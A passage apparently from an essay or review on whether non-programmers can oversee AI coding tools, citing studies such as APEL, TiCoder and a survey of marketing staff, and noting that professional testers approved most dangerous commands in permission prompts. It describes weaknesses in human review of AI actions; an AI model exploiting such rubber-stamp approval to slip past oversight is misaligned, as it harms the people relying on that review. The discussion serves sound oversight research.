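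The objection is convincing for routine permission requests, where people approve nearly everything, but less so for well-chosen questions about behaviour. APEL's students improved on the parser's choices without understanding the SQL, so people can give useful answers without being able to read code. Being able to read code doesn't guarantee useful answers either, since Anthropic's testers were professionals and still approved most of the dangerous commands.

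People who can't program have hardly taken part in this research. The TiCoder participants were programmers, Wen and colleagues' evaluators knew Python, and Sumner is an expert on the program he supervised. The closest evidence is Virk and Liu's survey of marketing and sales professionals, who often missed serious flaws in AI-generated analyses. These professionals had no test suite, and to get one they would have had to think of the cases to test.
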